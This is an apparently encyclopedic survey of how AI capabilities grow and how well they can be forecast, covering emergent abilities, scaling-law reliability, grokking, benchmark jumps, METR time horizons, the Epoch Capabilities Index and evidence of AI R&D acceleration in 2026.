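Luck can also make a gradual trend look abrupt. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that on some tasks they split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As models got larger, the share that succeeded changed continuously. If 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size may see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and conclude that the ability appeared at the larger size. Changing the scoring method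 would not fix this, since Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the loss.

### Predicting a task score in advance

Scores can improve smoothly and still be hard to predict, and predictability matters more than smoothness to anyone preparing for more capable AI. A common forecasting method assumes a straight-line relationship between a task's score and a simple transformation of the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement of this kind on only 18 (39%).

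Some of the other 28 tasks showed sudden jumps, but on others the scores were noisy, had no trend, went up and down, or got worse as models improved. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on one set of common-sense questions went up and down in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. The result therefore shows that a popular formula often fails, but not that 61% of abilities are unpredictable by any method.

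*Inverse Scaling* (2023), by McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, is about tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues describe a case involving TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat the misconceptions, probably because they had learned more of what people commonly write. But on a multiple-choice version, the largest Gopher model did much better than chance, while smaller Gopher models did not.

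Within a single model family, scores sometimes fall as models get larger and then recover, which gives a U-shaped curve. Suppose three models of increasing size score 50%, 45% and 40%. A straight line predicts 35% for the next model, but if that model is the first to learn to ignore the misleading cue, it might score 60%. The first three scores don't show where the curve will turn. Measuring them more precisely would not fix the forecast, because the error comes from assuming the wrong shape.

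Newer methods do better by using more information. Small models score near zero on hard tasks, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the models hints, such as the opening of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. With enough help, small models start to succeed, and scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and model size. The researchers fit one formula to all these scores, then use it to predict how a larger model would do with no help.

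They tried this on Delphi, a family of models built for such experiments, using GSM8K, the set of English maths problems on which Du and colleagues had found a threshold. Delphi models solved almost none of the problems until training used about 10^22 arithmetic operations, which would normally look like an emergent ability. In one version of the method, a second model that has seen the solution also influences each token. This version used only models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, and it predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. The standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

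The Delphi forecasts also support Zhao and colleagues' argument about luck. The average error was 3.3 points with several training runs at most model sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original run at each size.

These results are good evidence that a flat line at zero can be informative. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on models that already existed, and only one of the five model families was designed for studying scale. They also needed a worked solution to every question. Such solutions are hardest to get for problems that no current model can solve, which matter most for anticipating new abilities.

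Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on records of other models' training runs to forecast task scores. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted scores for the remainder on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. The method helps a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it needs data from the start of that run, so a government cannot use it to predict what a model ten times larger will do before its training begins.

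Forecasts based on computation can also go out of date as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that the best models reach with a given amount of training computation. Estimates from older models still held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding those estimates on difficult maths problems.

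### Sudden changes within one training run

Some of the clearest jumps occur while a single model is learning. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described one kind, which they called grokking. They trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorised the entries they had seen but kept failing on the others. Their scores on the unseen entries rose from near chance to almost perfect much later, in one case after about a thousand times as many training steps as memorising had taken.

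In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that one such network had learned to add by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. They measured how much the network depended on this method by removing the parts of its calculation that used it. This dependence grew gradually while the network's test score was still poor. The score was poor because the network also relied on memorised answers, and it jumped only near the end, as training removed them. A better measure therefore showed steady progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Nanda's team found that measure only by analysing the inside of a network that had already learned the task.

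Larger language models also go through sudden changes during training. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one involving induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the model reaches "Harry" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter". These components formed within a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. The change left a visible bump in the otherwise smooth loss curve.

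Such jumps are not always a product of the scoring method. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, often less than 1% of the training run apart. The timing varied between runs, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned the task.

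Changes inside a model may predict when an ability will appear during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when induction heads will form in individual training runs, based on an internal change that comes before they form.

These jumps may not show up between one released model and the next, because the earlier model had often learned the same skill by the end of its own training. Benchmarks also combine many skills. If a test depended equally on a thousand skills, and a model learned each one suddenly but at a different time, the score would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point and look smooth.

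Users could still see a sudden jump between models if the new model learned an important skill near the end of training and the previous one had stopped training shortly before learning it. They could also see a jump if many tasks depended on that skill, since those tasks would all improve together.

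## Language-model benchmarks since 2021: forecasts, jumps and overall trends

### Two forecasts that missed

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Two of them, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from high-school maths contests.

| Benchmark | Best score known to forecasters | Forecast for June 2022 | Range | Result |
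|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | over 20% extremely unlikely | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 90% interval ended below the result | 68% |

These misses show that progress beat expectations, but not that it was discontinuous, since forecasters can also misjudge a steady climb. They probably did so on MMLU, where the best score rose from 44% in 2020 to 60% in December 2021, 68% the following spring and 86% in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. The forecasting website also limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were.

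The record on MATH did jump, from near 7%, when Google announced its Minerva model on the day the forecasts closed. Had the forecast been scored a day earlier, it would have been six points too high instead of 38 too low. But there was hardly any earlier trend to compare this with, because the published attempts had used GPT-2 and GPT-3 without prompting them to write out their reasoning. Minerva combined a much larger model, extra training on mathematical text, written-out reasoning and a vote among many answers. As with Go, a large company had applied several available improvements at once to a problem that few people had worked on.

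The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, three years later than they did. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023. The actual scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted distributions. The commissioned forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

### Leaps on single benchmarks

The best-known jump of the next few years came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. Its tests included ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-3 had solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found that o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

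The scores in between make this jump less abrupt. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached about 20% in September 2024, and specialised programs in that year's ARC Prize contest had reached 55.5% on a separate set of hidden puzzles. o3 scored 20 to 32 points higher than the best earlier program of any kind. ARC Prize first estimated that o3 cost about $20 a puzzle in the cheaper run and $3,000 in the other, then said the second figure might be nearer $30,000. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. Much of the jump therefore came from spending more on each answer, and a graph of score against cost would show a gentler rise.

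OpenAI also reported that o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished, very hard maths problems, on which earlier models had scored under 2%. The released version scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The two tests differed in the version of the model, the amount of computation and the selection of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI's figure was false. But the model that users received represented a gain of about 8 points over five months, while the announcement had suggested a gain of 23 points in one month.

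Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has a fuller record. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

| Date | Best model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | about 5% | 0.05 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.15 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.23 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 0.45 |
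| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.61 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (revised version) | 41 |

Up to March, the odds of a right answer doubled slightly more often than every two and a half months. Over the next six months, they doubled about once a month. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported the September score. Removing faulty problems may have contributed to the rise, but even if a tenth of the old problems had been unsolvable, removing them would have raised the March score only to 42%. The September odds are also imprecise, because a score of 97.6% is consistent with 41 right answers out of 42, and one more mistake would have halved the odds. The data support a speed-up, but two scores six months apart can't show whether a single model was responsible for most of it.

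A test's design can also make steady improvement look sudden. The 100% limit on scores already distorts the trend, and questions of similar difficulty distort it further. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year. If a test's questions are spread evenly over ten units of difficulty, the model's score rises by 10 percentage points a year. If all the questions fall within one unit, the score goes from zero to 100% in a single year. Benchmark designers often make such jumps more likely by choosing problems just beyond current models' abilities.

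The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, also steepens the curve. The score depends on the square of a player's efficiency. A program that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as the human standard earns 1% for it, while twice as many moves earns 25% and 1.2 times as many earns 69%. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Some of the rise may therefore come from models wasting fewer moves on levels they could already finish. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so almost 30 points depended on the software around the model.

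### METR's time horizon

One way around the upper limit is to measure how hard a task a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs as its measure of difficulty. Its researchers time people on software tasks, run each model several times on the same tasks, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that chance can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was just over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on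 the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, might raise this length to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, the doubling time shortened to about 135 days, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

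The measured rate of progress depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the new estimates were lower for GPT-4 and higher for GPT-5. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and the rest were estimated.

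Individual models have still beaten the trend. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from five hours for a model released ten weeks earlier. The 12-hour estimate is less than three months ahead of the 131-day trend. By May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

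In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

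### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to avoid the upper limit on scores for any single one. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so easy tests can help distinguish weak models and hard tests strong ones. The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

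Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. The April date may be too early because that analysis fitted a line that could change slope but not jump, and such a line has to start steepening before a sudden gain in order to pass through it.

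A later analysis by Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The record rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. On the day o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. o1-mini beat the record set twelve weeks earlier by 6.6 points, which put it about ten months ahead of trend. By AI Impacts' measure, that is far smaller than a ten-year discontinuity.

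The change of slope had a larger effect than the initial jump. By June 2026 the record was 162.5, about 19 points above the older trend line, or three years of progress at the older rate. The jump accounts for only a quarter of that gap. The newer line also predicted later results well. It reaches 166 in September 2026, the score Lee gives GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

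The speed-up may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of maths tests, but not in WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a real change. Developers can check answers in maths and programming automatically, so they can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning. Progress may have been slower where checking is harder.

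### Will the curve flatten, and what are its units?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as an exponential. They argued that the gains from each source of improvement, such as larger base models or reasoning, speed up, then slow down and level off. Total progress can look exponential while new sources keep arriving, then flatten when they stop. Their fit to the data available in February 2026 put the point of fastest growth in the past.

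Horizons have since grown from hours to a working week, and GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was on trend, so the slowdown predicted by that fit has not happened. METR had already warned that when an S-curve is fitted to its early part, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The general argument could still be right, because growth could continue for years and then stop when the supply of new methods runs out. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect slower growth. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it became a large part. That post forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, so the forecast is still unresolved.

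Lewis (2026) objects more fundamentally, in *General capability*, that to say progress has sped up, you need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and no measure of AI capability has one. If an ECI point at 150 represents less improvement than one at 130, the bend in 2024 could disappear. The same problem affects any jump measured in years of progress, because the past rate also depends on the scale.

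METR's horizon has a natural unit, hours of human work, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from 20 to 40. The ECI uses a different scale, but both measures started rising faster in 2024. That makes it less likely that the acceleration came from a quirk of one scale, though both measures emphasize programming heavily. A trend line that keeps predicting the next score is also useful for forecasting even if its units don't represent equal advances.

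### Signs of a second acceleration in 2026

Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

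The data may contain a jump as well as a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, a larger kind of model, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The graph has too few models to distinguish this from a steeper slope alone.

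METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present speed-up. This is relevant to the self-improvement argument, which earlier benchmark records could not test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' labour to double overall progress. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods, so doubling progress through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, and the computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, labour must speed up by the square of that, four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. The estimate rests on a very simple model, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain of about twelve times.

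Training loss has changed much more sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same private code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ECI shows no matching break. This reverses the pattern in the experiments on emergent abilities, where the loss fell smoothly while task scores jumped. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it would not reflect that difference.

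### Crashing waves or rising tides?

These indices measure how fast models improve, but not how many kinds of work change at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens and colleagues at MIT, addresses this. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, then moves on to the next group. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on most tasks together. The researchers tested models on more than 3,000 text-based work tasks and collected over 17,000 evaluations of the results by people who do such work. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for tasks ten times as long, which supports the rising tide.

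METR's curve is much steeper. Its 2025 paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes k equal to 1 in the formula. Success then falls from 76% on a 19-minute task to 24% on one ten times as long, a drop of 52 points. But the wave is still gradual. A model succeeds 9% of the time on a task ten times longer than its 50% horizon, and the horizon must grow a hundredfold to raise that to 91%. This takes nearly four years if horizons double every seven months, and two years if they double every 3.6 months.

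The MIT result also shows how much a horizon can exaggerate progress. If success falls by 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in task length, a model that improves by 6.6 points on every task multiplies its 50% horizon by ten, although workers would notice only slightly better results.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap. A long programming task often requires many steps that depend on one another, so one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A long report may take a person hours just because it contains a lot of text, which a language model produces easily. Mixing occupations also flattens the curve. If short legal tasks are as hard for AI as long marketing tasks, length will predict little about difficulty across the collection, even if it matters within each occupation. Errors in the recorded human times would have the same effect.

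Scoring also affects the results. METR's automatic tests usually require a program to work, whereas a human judge can accept a document with small faults. That could make long tasks look easier in the MIT study, since under all-or-nothing scoring each extra step is another chance to fail. But human judges can also be stricter. METR reports that its own results drop substantially when people assess all of an AI agent's work, because code can pass the tests and still be unfit to use.

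In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Real work inside companies can be harder still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee.
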